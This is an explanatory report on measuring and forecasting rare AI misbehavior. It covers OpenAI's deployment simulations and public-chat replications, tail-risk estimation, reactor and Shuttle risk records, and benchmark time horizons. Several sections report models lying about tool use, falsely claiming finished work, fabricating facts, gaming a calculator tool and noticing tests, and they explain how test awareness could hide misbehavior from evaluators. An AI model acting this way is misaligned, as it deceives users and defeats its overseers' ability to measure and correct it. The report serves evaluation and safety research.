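The simulation was clearly better for GPT-5.1, which differed a lot from its predecessor. When a release changes less, the simulation's errors can be larger than the changes it is meant to predict.

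The formal test against "no change" depends almost entirely on three types of misbehavior that are common or badly predicted. A positive difference in this table means the simulation did worse.

| Type | Forecast | "No change" | Outcome | Difference in loss per 100,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 | +99.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 | +57.0 |
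| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 | −97.4 |
| The other 17 types | | | | +5.4 |

Without the fabricated facts type, the total would have favored the simulation. Twenty types from one release are too few to establish an advantage when a single type can decide the result, so the test doesn't show that the simulation is useless.

Some of the bias might be correctable. The simulation underestimated harassment by a factor of 1.8 for GPT-5.1, 1.9 for GPT-5.2 and 1.7 for GPT-5.4. Multiplying the GPT-5.4 forecast by the average of the first two factors would have given 68 per 100,000, close to the observed 63.4. The same correction fails for hate speech, which the simulation underestimated for GPT-5.1 and overestimated for GPT-5.2. With only two earlier releases to learn from, a developer couldn't have known which of the two corrections to trust.

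### Where the errors came from

A forecast can miss because people talk to the new model about different things, or because the simulation doesn't behave like the real product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again after its release, this time on its own users' conversations. The error then splits into two factors:

forecast / outcome = (simulation on old conversations / simulation on new conversations) × (simulation on new conversations / outcome)

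The first factor measures the effect of the change in conversations, because both of its parts use the same model and simulated environment. The second factor measures the effect of the environment. Suppose the observed rate is 20 per 100,000, and the simulation gives 15 on old conversations and 10 on new ones. The change in conversations makes the forecast 1.5x too high, and the environment makes it 2x too low. These errors partly cancel, leaving the forecast only 1.33x too low, so a forecast can look accurate even when the separate errors are larger.

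Flaws in the simulated environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5x. Changed conversations can therefore explain a factor of at most 2.5 in the 21x error on calculator hacking, and the environment explains the remaining factor of at least eight. Calculator hacking happens through the browser tool, so its rate probably depends heavily on how faithfully the simulation reproduces that tool.

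Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the software that runs the product. They have since fixed this mismatch. If they are right, the largest errors in forecasts from the repaired system should be much smaller, and a few more releases would be enough to check this.

Williams and colleagues found that the weekly rate of a typical type of misbehavior varied more while a single model was in service than between successive models. Some of this variation may come from OpenAI's own adjustments, such as new standing instructions to the model. The sample of GPT-5.2 conversations ended on January 31, almost six weeks before the GPT-5.4 window opened, and Williams and colleagues now think more recent conversations might have given better forecasts.

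### Revisions and corrections

The revision of the registered forecasts and the later corrections to the baselines each changed the results:

| Stage | Lower loss than "no change" | Lower loss than challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of March 6, before release | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| Forecasts of April 20, outcomes unseen | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
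| After the corrections | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

The only forecasts made before the release did not clearly outperform either rival method. The revised forecasts appeared to do much better than the challenging prompts, but Williams and colleagues then found that they had miscalculated the prompts' predictions in a way that favored their own method. They corrected the error and don't treat the final p-value of 0.047 as confirmation.

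The other change, from p = 0.20 to p = 0.66, came entirely from correcting one copying mistake. Someone had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made "no change" look like a very poor forecast for GPT-5.4. OpenAI's summary describes the forecasts as preregistered and doesn't mention the revision or the corrections.

### A test with public conversations

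Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users agreed to publication in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues had each of three newer models write a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misbehavior in these replies with the rates in real use.

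The simulation with WildChat conversations, which are two to three years old, had a mean error of 2.44x, compared with 1.75x with recent private conversations. The difference is statistically significant, but the WildChat error is surprisingly small given the age of the conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat simulation correctly predicted which would misbehave less, compared with 50% for random guessing.

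*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models. The line through predicted and observed rates had a slope of 1.2 on logarithmic scales, so observed rates were roughly proportional to predicted ones. But the correlation was only 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the observed rates. An outside evaluator could use such predictions to tell a misbehavior that happens once in 1,000 responses from one that happens once in 100,000, but not to check whether a model stays within a limit of 50 cases per 100,000.

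The predictions were much worse for six types of misbehavior that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, systems that carry out long tasks with tools. These types include lying about tools and claiming to have finished work. The prediction errors for these types were about 37 times larger than those for the others, but a few very large errors probably dominate that figure, because the average error for all the deception-related types was 3.6x. The poor predictions are unsurprising, since about two thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations had at most two user messages.

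WildChat conversations from 2023 elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at about the real rate, even though the original conversations could not have shown that behavior. Old conversations can therefore reveal new misbehavior when the model causes it and an ordinary request triggers it.

Outside evaluators usually can't see a model's chain of thought. Without it, the average error on the deception-related types rose from 3.6x to 4.0x. For concealed uncertainty, where grading depends on the model's actual confidence, the error roughly tripled.

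Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with an OpenAI model as the judge. For the 11 models that both methods covered, their ranking almost matched that of Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented scenarios (a rank correlation of 0.97). They acknowledge that the judge may favor OpenAI's models. Replacing it with an older judge barely changed the order, but that judge was also from OpenAI. They had no observed rates from the other companies, so they could only check their ranking against Petri's.

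### When a model recognizes a test

Conventional tests can also be inaccurate because a model may behave differently when it notices that it is being tested. To see how noticeable the tests are, Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They also searched the chain of thought for remarks about being in a safety test and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about graders or oversight.

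| Sign of awareness | Real conversations | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript classified as a test | 5.4% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84% to 76% |
| Remarks about being in a safety test | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |

For simulated conversations, the first figure was 5.1%, and all three were within a factor of 2.6 of the real rates. The detector mostly relied on obvious clues in the conventional tests, such as exam-style questions.

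Test results could be very wrong if a model recognizes when it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 of every 100,000 conversations it thinks are real and never in those it thinks are tests. If it recognizes 99% of test conversations, the test will show one case per 100,000. In real use, where it mistakes 5.4% of conversations for tests, the rate will be about 95 per 100,000. The deployment simulation would also give about 95. Real models are less extreme, and awareness can also increase misbehavior in tests, since a model that thinks its surroundings are fake may be more careless.

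These figures are reassuring but narrow. In this experiment GPT-5.2 continued conversations it had written itself. In a real forecast, the new model continues an older model's conversation, and the change of style could be a clue that it is being tested. Spotting a test when asked is also different from thinking about tests unprompted.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports less reassuring results from a later simulation, which was based on employees' past work with Codex, the company's coding agent. Astra's chain of thought showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work. Several models produced the original work, so differences between models may explain part of the gap. OpenAI also reports that rates of metagaming were almost identical in simulated and real work. Still, test awareness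 in about one task in ten could considerably distort a forecast of rare misbehavior.

### Agents and later forecasts

Coding agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because they read files, run programs and send requests over a network. Developers often can't recreate the original environment exactly, and running an untested model on live systems could cause the harm they are trying to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original record of the task, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to some services.

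They then showed a judge one real and one simulated ending and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no such help and 49.5% when it had all of it. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would pick the simulated one 50% of the time. The researchers had tuned the simulator against this judge, so a different judge might find clues that this one missed. GPT-5.4's simulated rates of misbehavior were close to its real ones in the same kind of work, which is a stronger check on the simulator.

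OpenAI has since published forecasts for newer models. In the GPT-5.5 card, it estimates that about 0.056% of the model's responses would potentially break its harassment policy. The estimate does not account for OpenAI's other safeguards, so a fair check would have to count responses before those safeguards act. OpenAI calls the method "still experimental" and warns of significant biases. It also suspects that removing personal details from conversations causes some responses to be wrongly flagged for fabricated facts, the category that most affected the GPT-5.4 comparison.

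The Astra card emphasizes the comparison between models more than the absolute rate of misbehavior. In 54,218 simulated coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses as severe and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's, a reduction of 53%. Because these counts are small, sampling error alone makes any reduction from about 30% to 69% plausible. In the direct comparison with real work, the judge picked Astra's simulated version as the real one 42.6% of the time, somewhat below the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

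In discussing these forecasts, neither card compares the predicted rates of misbehavior with the rates observed after release. The forecasts are specific enough to check, and OpenAI has the data. Until it publishes the outcomes, the evidence on how large the forecast errors are comes mainly from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and only the GPT-5.4 forecast was blind.

### A developer checking itself

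OpenAI built the models, made the forecasts, supplied the grader and counted the outcomes. Its researchers reported that their primary hypothesis failed and corrected errors that had favored them, which is evidence of their honesty. But nobody outside the company can repeat the main comparison without its private records. The WildChat study doesn't remove this dependence on OpenAI, because Sheahan and Carroll were also on the original team and the observed rates again come from OpenAI.

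The shared grader could also miss a change in how a model reasons. The grader counts a fact as fabricated only if the chain of thought indicates that the model knew it was false. If a new model stops writing down that knowledge, the predicted and observed rates will fall together, and the forecast will look as accurate as before. This is a practical concern because OpenAI reports that Astra's chain of thought reveals less about its misbehavior than earlier models' did.

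The team also excluded business accounts, use through other companies' software, conversations with attached files, temporary chats, and everyone who had opted out of sharing data for model improvement. They applied the same exclusions to the forecast and the outcome, so we can infer little about the excluded conversations from a small error. People may well choose temporary chats because the subject is sensitive, and the rates there could be quite different.

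Finally, a simulation can miss rare behaviors. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behaviors rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At exactly that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages has a 37% chance of containing no cases.

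## Estimating events too rare to appear in a test

A test that finds no cases of a misbehavior is evidence that the misbehavior is uncommon, because a common one would probably have appeared. How low a rate the test can rule out depends mainly on the number of responses, and for the most serious harms no affordable number is enough. Evaluators then have to estimate a rate they have never observed. Engineers who build reactors and spacecraft have made such estimates for decades, and evaluators can now compare some of those estimates with what happened.

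### What a clean test rules out

Suppose every response has the same probability p of containing a misbehavior. The chance that N independent responses contain none is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3 / N

After 100,000 clean responses, the bound is 3 in 100,000, which allows up to 3,000 expected cases in 100 million uses. To lower the bound to 1 in 100 million, an evaluator would need 300 million clean responses.

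*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general interval, which also covers tests that find some cases. After a clean test, its upper limit at 95% confidence is about 3.7 / N, and its lower limit is zero, however long the test. To get a useful lower limit, Nazeri and colleagues search for harmful responses to a given prompt and add up the exact probabilities that the model assigns to them. The true probability of a harmful response to that prompt must be at least that total. This minimum can prove that a model exceeds an allowed probability, but it can't prove that the model stays within it.

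The 3/N bound also assumes a perfect grader. If the grader misses half of all cases, the bound on the true rate doubles.

### What counts as a case

The expected number of incidents is the failure probability multiplied by the number of uses, so the forecast depends on how "failure" is defined. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) gave several models the same 90 prompts on subjects such as fraud and weapons. In a conventional test with three responses per prompt, Gemma 3N E4B and GPT-OSS-20B had nearly equal safety scores, 0.978 and 0.989. Broadwater then collected 100 responses per prompt and calculated the expected failures in 100,000 queries under three definitions of failure.

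| What counts as a failure | Gemma | GPT-OSS | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5,361 | 1,262 | 4.2 |
| Harmful content or no clear refusal | 19,504 | 1,715 | 11.4 |
| Either of these, or gibberish | 19,504 | 7,821 | 2.5 |

GPT-OSS has the lower failure rate under every definition, but its expected number of failures varies sixfold between definitions. The figures are for 100,000 queries like the test prompts, so they are weak evidence about ordinary traffic.

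Repeating prompts also weakens the assumption that responses are independent. If none of a model's 9,000 responses had failed and the responses were independent, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 1 in 3,000. But if each of the 90 prompts either always or never caused a failure, the test would contain only 90 independent observations, and the bound for new prompts would be 1 in 30.

### Extrapolating from the worst queries

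Evaluators can learn more from a test without failures by measuring how close each query came to causing one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that a response to it contains the misbehavior. A request that a chatbot refuses in a short test may still succeed once in 10,000 tries. Jones and colleagues use the highest elicitation probabilities in the test to forecast the highest in a much larger set of queries.

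Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The tenth-worst succeeds once in a million tries (10⁻⁶) and the worst once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, between the worst 1 in 100 queries and the worst 1 in 1,000. If it shrinks by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the worst of 10,000 queries will succeed about once in 460 tries, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60.

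The actual method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, the method fits a straight line to the ten highest scores,

ln S(ψ) = a · ψ + b

and extends it. The reason for a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums. The largest values in many kinds of data follow one of three standard patterns, and in one of them, the Gumbel, this line is straight. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel partly by analogy with the way language models improve during training, so the choice needed testing.

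The researchers had a version of Claude trained only to be helpful write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared most of them with results from sets of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. In most tests, the misbehavior was producing one specific sentence, because they could calculate its probability directly instead of sampling thousands of responses. They report average errors as powers of ten, which the table shows as factors.

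| Quantity forecast | Gumbel tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | about 50x | about 240x |
| Share of queries above a set probability | about 6x | about 4,500x |
| Chance of at least one case | about 20x | about 330x |

Although the average error was 50x, Jones and colleagues report that 72% of their forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average.

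The log-normal method fits a bell curve to the scores of all the queries. It underestimated the highest elicitation probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. One reason is that ordinary queries determine most of the fit, even though the worst ones create most of the risk. Another is that a bell curve thins out increasingly fast toward its end. A bell curve through the two points in the earlier example would put the worst of 100,000 queries at 0.7%, while the straight line puts it at 1.7%. Small errors in the tail become much larger in estimates of how many queries pass a threshold, which explains the error of 4,500x.

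In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key word. The average error was only about 1.5x, but the probabilities in that test were much higher, and an estimate near 1 cannot be too low by a large factor because a probability cannot exceed 1.

The forecasts were modestly useful for ranking. When Jones and colleagues used them to choose which of two models would find the more effective query on a fixed budget, they chose correctly 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the true probabilities differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

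All these tests drew the small and large sets from the same source, so they check only the effect of having more queries. Real users may ask different things, and attackers adapt. Jones and colleagues report that the large sets were at most 1,000 times bigger than the small ones. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase, though they think that forecasting for billions of queries needs only slightly more extrapolation.

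### Making the rare event common

Importance sampling avoids extrapolation by drawing responses from a version of the model altered to give harmful responses more often, then weighting them to correct for the alteration. Each harmful response x gets weight p(x) / q(x), where p(x) is the probability that the original model gives x and q(x) is the probability that the altered model does. If 5 of 500 responses from the altered model are harmful, and the original model is 10,000 times less likely to give each of those 5, the original model's estimated rate of harmful responses is 5/500 × 1/10,000, or one in a million.

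Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, create the altered model by shifting the original's internal activations away from refusal. They tested the method on 313 harmful requests and five small open models, comparing an estimate from 1,000 responses to each request with a direct count from 10,000. The estimates mostly agreed with the counts, and across their tests importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting.

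The direct counts are imprecise where the method would be most useful. Ten cases in 10,000 responses are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.8 per 1,000, and a single case is consistent with a proportionally much wider range. The comparison also leaves out requests for which the direct count was zero. If importance sampling gave a rate of 1 in 1,000 for such a request, the comparison would miss the error, even though the estimate would almost certainly be too high. Some of the estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which no direct count could confirm.

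Even an exact rate for one request may not apply when the request is reworded. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request, the estimated probability of a harmful response from the model Phi-4 rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. They therefore split 7,725 rewritten requests at random, used 30% to predict the highest probabilities in the other 70%, and found good agreement. But the second set was only a little over twice as large, and the probabilities in both sets were importance-sampling estimates rather than measured outcomes, so any bias common to both would go unnoticed.

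In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for estimating how often random input would make a particular word or word fragment a model's top choice. To check the estimates, they ran tiny models with one to four layers on 4.3 billion random inputs each and measured the rates, which were between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each estimation method got only 65,536 runs, too few for direct sampling to find most of the events. The measured rates are still noisy for the rarest events, which occur only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs.

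Two versions of importance sampling did best. A simple bell-curve extrapolation was barely better than giving the same answer for every event. Wu and Hilton scored each estimate q of a true rate p with

loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

which is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. This suits safety work better than the loss that OpenAI used for its forecasts, which penalizes overestimates more.

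Importance sampling needs at least one example of the event, which is sometimes impractical to find. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried a method that needs no examples. It splits the model's final internal state into two parts, assumes that they vary independently, and recombines the parts from different runs, so the 65,536 runs give 4.3 billion artificial combinations. This method did worse than importance sampling but better than the bell-curve method.

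Another approach estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use it to estimate how often a model gives extremely long or repetitive answers. Suppose they keep the prompts with the longest 10% of answers, generate similar prompts whose answers also pass that length cutoff, and repeat both steps twice more. If 30% of the final set passes the target length, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 in 10,000. Their prompts come from an artificial distribution of word fragments, and they warn that the results do not estimate how often the behavior occurs in deployment.

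### Nuclear reactors

Nuclear engineers also multiply the probabilities of successive steps, such as a pipe breaking and then the emergency cooling failing. They cannot run a reactor thousands of times to measure these probabilities, so they estimate each one from equipment records and judgment. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published WASH-1400, the first systematic study of this kind, which put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

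Commercial reactors worldwide have since accumulated roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so WASH-1400's rate implies about one core melt. Five reactors have melted down in three accidents: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. The estimate was too low by a factor of five if we count reactors, or three if we count accidents. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of three or more independent accidents would be about 8%.

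This comparison is somewhat unfair to WASH-1400, which analyzed two American plants. Chernobyl had a very different design, and a tsunami caused the Fukushima accident. US reactors alone have run for about 5,000 reactor-years with one core melt. WASH-1400's rate implies a 22% chance of at least one in that time, so the US record is consistent with it. But one core melt is consistent with any rate from about 1 in 900 to 1 in 200,000 per reactor-year, so the record could rule out few, if any, plausible estimates.

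The NRC later adopted a benchmark of less than one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years. By the 3/N rule, showing this from experience alone would take 30,000 reactor-years without such an accident, or more than 300 years for the current US fleet.

WASH-1400 did better on the causes of accidents. It found that relatively small failures contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks regulators had focused on, and the accident at Three Mile Island began with a small failure. The accident supports the report's account of how accidents happen, but not its estimate of 1 in 20,000.

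### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle is a rare case in which two groups gave very different risk estimates and the flight record was long enough to choose between them. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of Challenger. In his appendix to its report, he wrote that NASA managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100.

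NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The engineers' estimate of the loss rate was too low by a factor of 1.5, which chance could easily explain. The managers' estimate was too low by a factor of about 1,500. If it had been right, the odds against two or more losses would have been over a million to one.

NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The flight record before Challenger could not have settled the disagreement, because twenty-four successful flights give an upper bound of about 1 in 8 on the failure rate, which is consistent with both estimates. Feynman reported that a range safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. The officer allowed for better parts and inspection and thought that a rate slightly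 below 1 in 100 might be achievable. His estimate from similar rockets was far more accurate than the managers' figure.

Near the end of the Shuttle program, NASA used 30 years of flight experience to recalculate the risk of earlier flights. It estimated a risk of roughly 1 in 10 for the early flights and about 1 in 90 for those at the end. At 1 in 10, the first 25 flights would have had 2.5 losses on average. There was one, so either NASA was a little lucky or the recalculated risk is too high. NASA's analysts knew how both Shuttles had failed, so their figures are explanations, not forecasts, but they show that an average risk of 1 in 68 can combine periods with very different risks.

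### An airport model tested elsewhere

When accidents are more frequent, engineers can test a risk model on places whose accidents were not used to build it. A report from the National Academies Press describes such a test for a model of the risk that planes run off a runway or land short of it. The researchers compared the model's estimates for eight US airports with accident records from 1981 onward. The rates in the table are per 10 million landings or takeoffs, except in the last row, which combines the two.

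| Type of accident | Accidents | Estimated rate | Actual rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing, ran off the end | 3 | 3.7 | 1.6 | 2.3x too high |
| Landing, touched down short | 2 | 0.64 | 1.1 | 1.7x too low |
| Landing, veered off the side | 5 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 1.4x too low |
| Takeoff, ran off the end | 5 | 0.86 | 2.6 | 3x too low |
| Takeoff, veered off the side | 0 | 0.79 | 0 | No accidents |
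| All types | 15 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 1.03x too low |

The researchers call the agreement excellent, and it is for the total, partly because overestimates for some types offset underestimates for others. The rates for individual types are off by up to a factor of three, and an airport needs those rates to decide whether to lengthen the safety area for takeoffs or landings.

Some of this is due to the small number of accidents. With 15 accidents, chance alone typically moves the total by about 25%, so an error of 3% involves some luck. For planes that run off the end on takeoff, the estimated rate implies between one and two accidents, and five or more would happen only about 3% of the time. The actual rates are also partly estimates, because the researchers had no online traffic records from before 2000 and assumed traffic had grown by 5% a year.

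### Precursors and near misses

When the final event is too rare to count, engineers can count the events that lead up to it. In precursor analysis, they multiply the number of each kind of near miss by the probability that it would have become an accident:

expected accidents = sum of (number of precursors × probability that each becomes an accident)

Suppose a group of reactors runs for 1,000 reactor-years without a core melt, but a relief valve sticks open 20 times. If each stuck valve had a 1 in 500 chance of causing a melt, the expected number of melts is 0.04, or one per 25,000 reactor-years. The clean record alone gives only an upper bound of about one per 330 reactor-years. The estimate from valve failures is much more specific, but it depends on the 1 in 500 figure, which nobody has observed. If the true chance is 1 in 50, the risk is ten times higher.

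Near misses can also reveal an accident sequence before it causes serious damage. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators wrongly cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power, and they recognized the problem in time. Eighteen months later, much the same sequence melted part of the core at Three Mile Island.

AI developers can count comparable events, such as times a safeguard blocked an agent from exceeding its permissions. They can also check some factors in a larger harm estimate, such as how often dangerous requests get past a chatbot's refusals. Jones and colleagues suggest monitoring the highest elicitation probability in live use, which would show when a model is approaching a failure.

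Accurate estimates of precursors don't guarantee an accurate estimate of the catastrophe. For example, the airport model predicted 3.1 overruns, in which a plane runs off the end of the runway, per 10 million takeoffs, including minor ones. The actual rate was 3.7. But the model predicted that only 28% of those overruns would be accidents with serious injuries or damage, and the actual share was 71%. That share comes from only seven overruns, five of them accidents, but the national share was also higher than the model's, at 50%. A test that counted only overruns would have missed most of the error.

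People can also draw the wrong conclusion from a near miss. Before the Challenger accident, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the Shuttle's booster rockets on several flights. In one case the gas had burned a third of the way through a seal, and managers called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not expected any erosion, so the erosion showed that they didn't understand how the seals behaved.

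A catastrophe may also have a cause that ordinary near misses don't involve. If three backup generators each fail once in 100 attempts, and the failures are independent, all three will fail together about once in a million attempts. A flood that reaches all of them can make the risk far higher, and years of records on single failures would not show this. The tsunami at Fukushima disabled most of the plant's backup power in this way.

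An AI model that behaves well whenever it recognizes a test might show no precursors of catastrophic behavior during testing, and its developer could wrongly conclude that it is safe. To detect such a model, Wu and Hilton propose estimating the chance of catastrophic behavior over a range of inputs broad enough to include any it might receive in use. Their experiments covered only outputs of a single word or word fragment from tiny models, so nobody yet knows how accurate such an estimate would be for a system that plans and acts.

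## Capability scores against measured effects on real work

Successes on a test are far easier to count than catastrophes, so developers have many precise scores for what their models can do. People use these scores to estimate effects that the tests don't measure, such as how much faster programmers will work or how many more novices will complete a difficult laboratory procedure. Researchers have now measured some of these effects directly.

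### From the benchmark's questions to similar ones

How well a benchmark score predicts a model's accuracy on similar questions depends partly on how the model fails. Suppose a model always solves the same 80 questions on a 100-question benchmark and always fails the other 20. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, but the estimate of its generalized accuracy, on the wider population of similar questions, has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 72% to 88%.

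Now suppose a second model solves every question 80% of the time. If the evaluator asks each question once, the standard error is again 4 points. Asking each question ten times lowers it to about 1.3. For the first model, repetition would add nothing, and only new questions would narrow the interval. With n questions and K attempts at each, the general formula for generalized accuracy is

squared standard error = (variance between questions) / n + (average variance within a question) / (n · K)

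For benchmark accuracy, only the second term counts.

NIST recommends separating the two kinds of variance with generalized linear mixed models. The simplest version assumes

log(p / (1 − p)) = the AI model's ability − the question's difficulty

where p is the chance of a correct answer, and treats the difficulties as random draws from a wider population. NIST tried the approach on 22 language models and three benchmarks. The language models averaged about 83% on both word problems about simple tables and questions about whether an argument is logically valid. On the table problems, they were more consistent when they repeated a question but varied more from one question to the next. An evaluator who wants a more precise score should therefore add new questions for the tables, while repeated attempts help more with the arguments. The method gives narrower intervals than simple averaging,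 but only if its assumptions about the questions are roughly right.

### From a solved task to saved time

Even a perfect estimate of generalized accuracy applies only to questions like those in the benchmark. *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), advises evaluators to consider whether they want to measure an abstract skill or predict a real outcome. It also warns that automated grading favors skills a machine can easily score.

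Predicting how much time an AI will save requires facts that a benchmark score doesn't include. Suppose a programmer asks an AI for a solution, checks it, and does the task by hand if the AI has failed. If p is the AI's success rate, then

expected time = time to prompt and check + (1 − p) × time by hand

An AI with the same benchmark score can save a programmer time or slow them down, depending on how long prompting and checking take. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand, the AI succeeds 80% of the time, and the programmer does the task by hand when it fails. If prompting and checking take 25 minutes, the expected time is 37 minutes, a saving of 38%. If they take 55 minutes, the expected time is 67 minutes, which is 12% longer than working by hand.

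The time spent also depends on whether failures are predictable. A programmer who could recognize in advance the 20% of tasks the AI cannot do would do those by hand, and the average in the first case would fall from 37 minutes to 32. Researchers at Princeton University, in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), report that AI agents often fail unpredictably, succeeding and failing at the same task on different attempts. They add that 90% accuracy may be enough for an assistant whose work people check but not for a system that works alone.

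### The time horizon as a measuring instrument

METR, a research organization that tests advanced AI systems, tries to express capability in units closer to real work. Its time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes with a given success rate. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes an average of the successful times. Each AI model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to its results:

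p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. Setting p to 80% gives

80% time horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

A model's 50% and 80% horizons can be very different. On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. METR later enlarged the set of tasks and corrected its calculations. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces METR's current data, gives a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours, almost unchanged, and an 80% horizon of about 49 minutes, nearly double the earlier figure.

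Neither number measures how long a model can work unsupervised. The people who set the times were also new to each task, so METR compares them to new hires rather than to employees who know the project. Human time is also an imperfect measure of how difficult a task is for a model. NIST found only a weak relationship between the difficulty that question writers assigned and the difficulty for language models. One of the time horizon's creators warned in January that many people overstate its precision (METR, 2026).

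The March 2026 correction removed a mistaken penalty on steep curves, which had made every fitted curve slightly too shallow (METR, 2026). A strong model solves most of the tasks, and a shallower curve through those successes falls to 50% at a longer task length. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizons as if the model had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is better than it actually did. Surprisingly, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fitted curve shallower, which lengthens the 50% horizon. Without those failures the curve is steeper, and the 80% horizon nearly doubles to over two hours.

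METR tried several other reasonable ways to analyze Opus 4.6's results:

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Correct for errors in the human task times | 7 h 38 min |
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min |
| Do both | 5 h 20 min |

The human times need correcting because many are estimates. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer and had estimated the rest. About a fifth of such estimates are probably off by more than a factor of four. The longest times are probably too long, because overestimated tasks are more likely to be among the longest. The size of the correction is very uncertain, and METR can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

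The figure is lower on private tasks almost entirely because Opus 4.6 did very well on a few public tasks in AI research. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on those tasks. Earlier models' horizons also depended on a small number of tasks. The forum post *how to game the metr plot* counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that contained the leading models' horizons in 2025.

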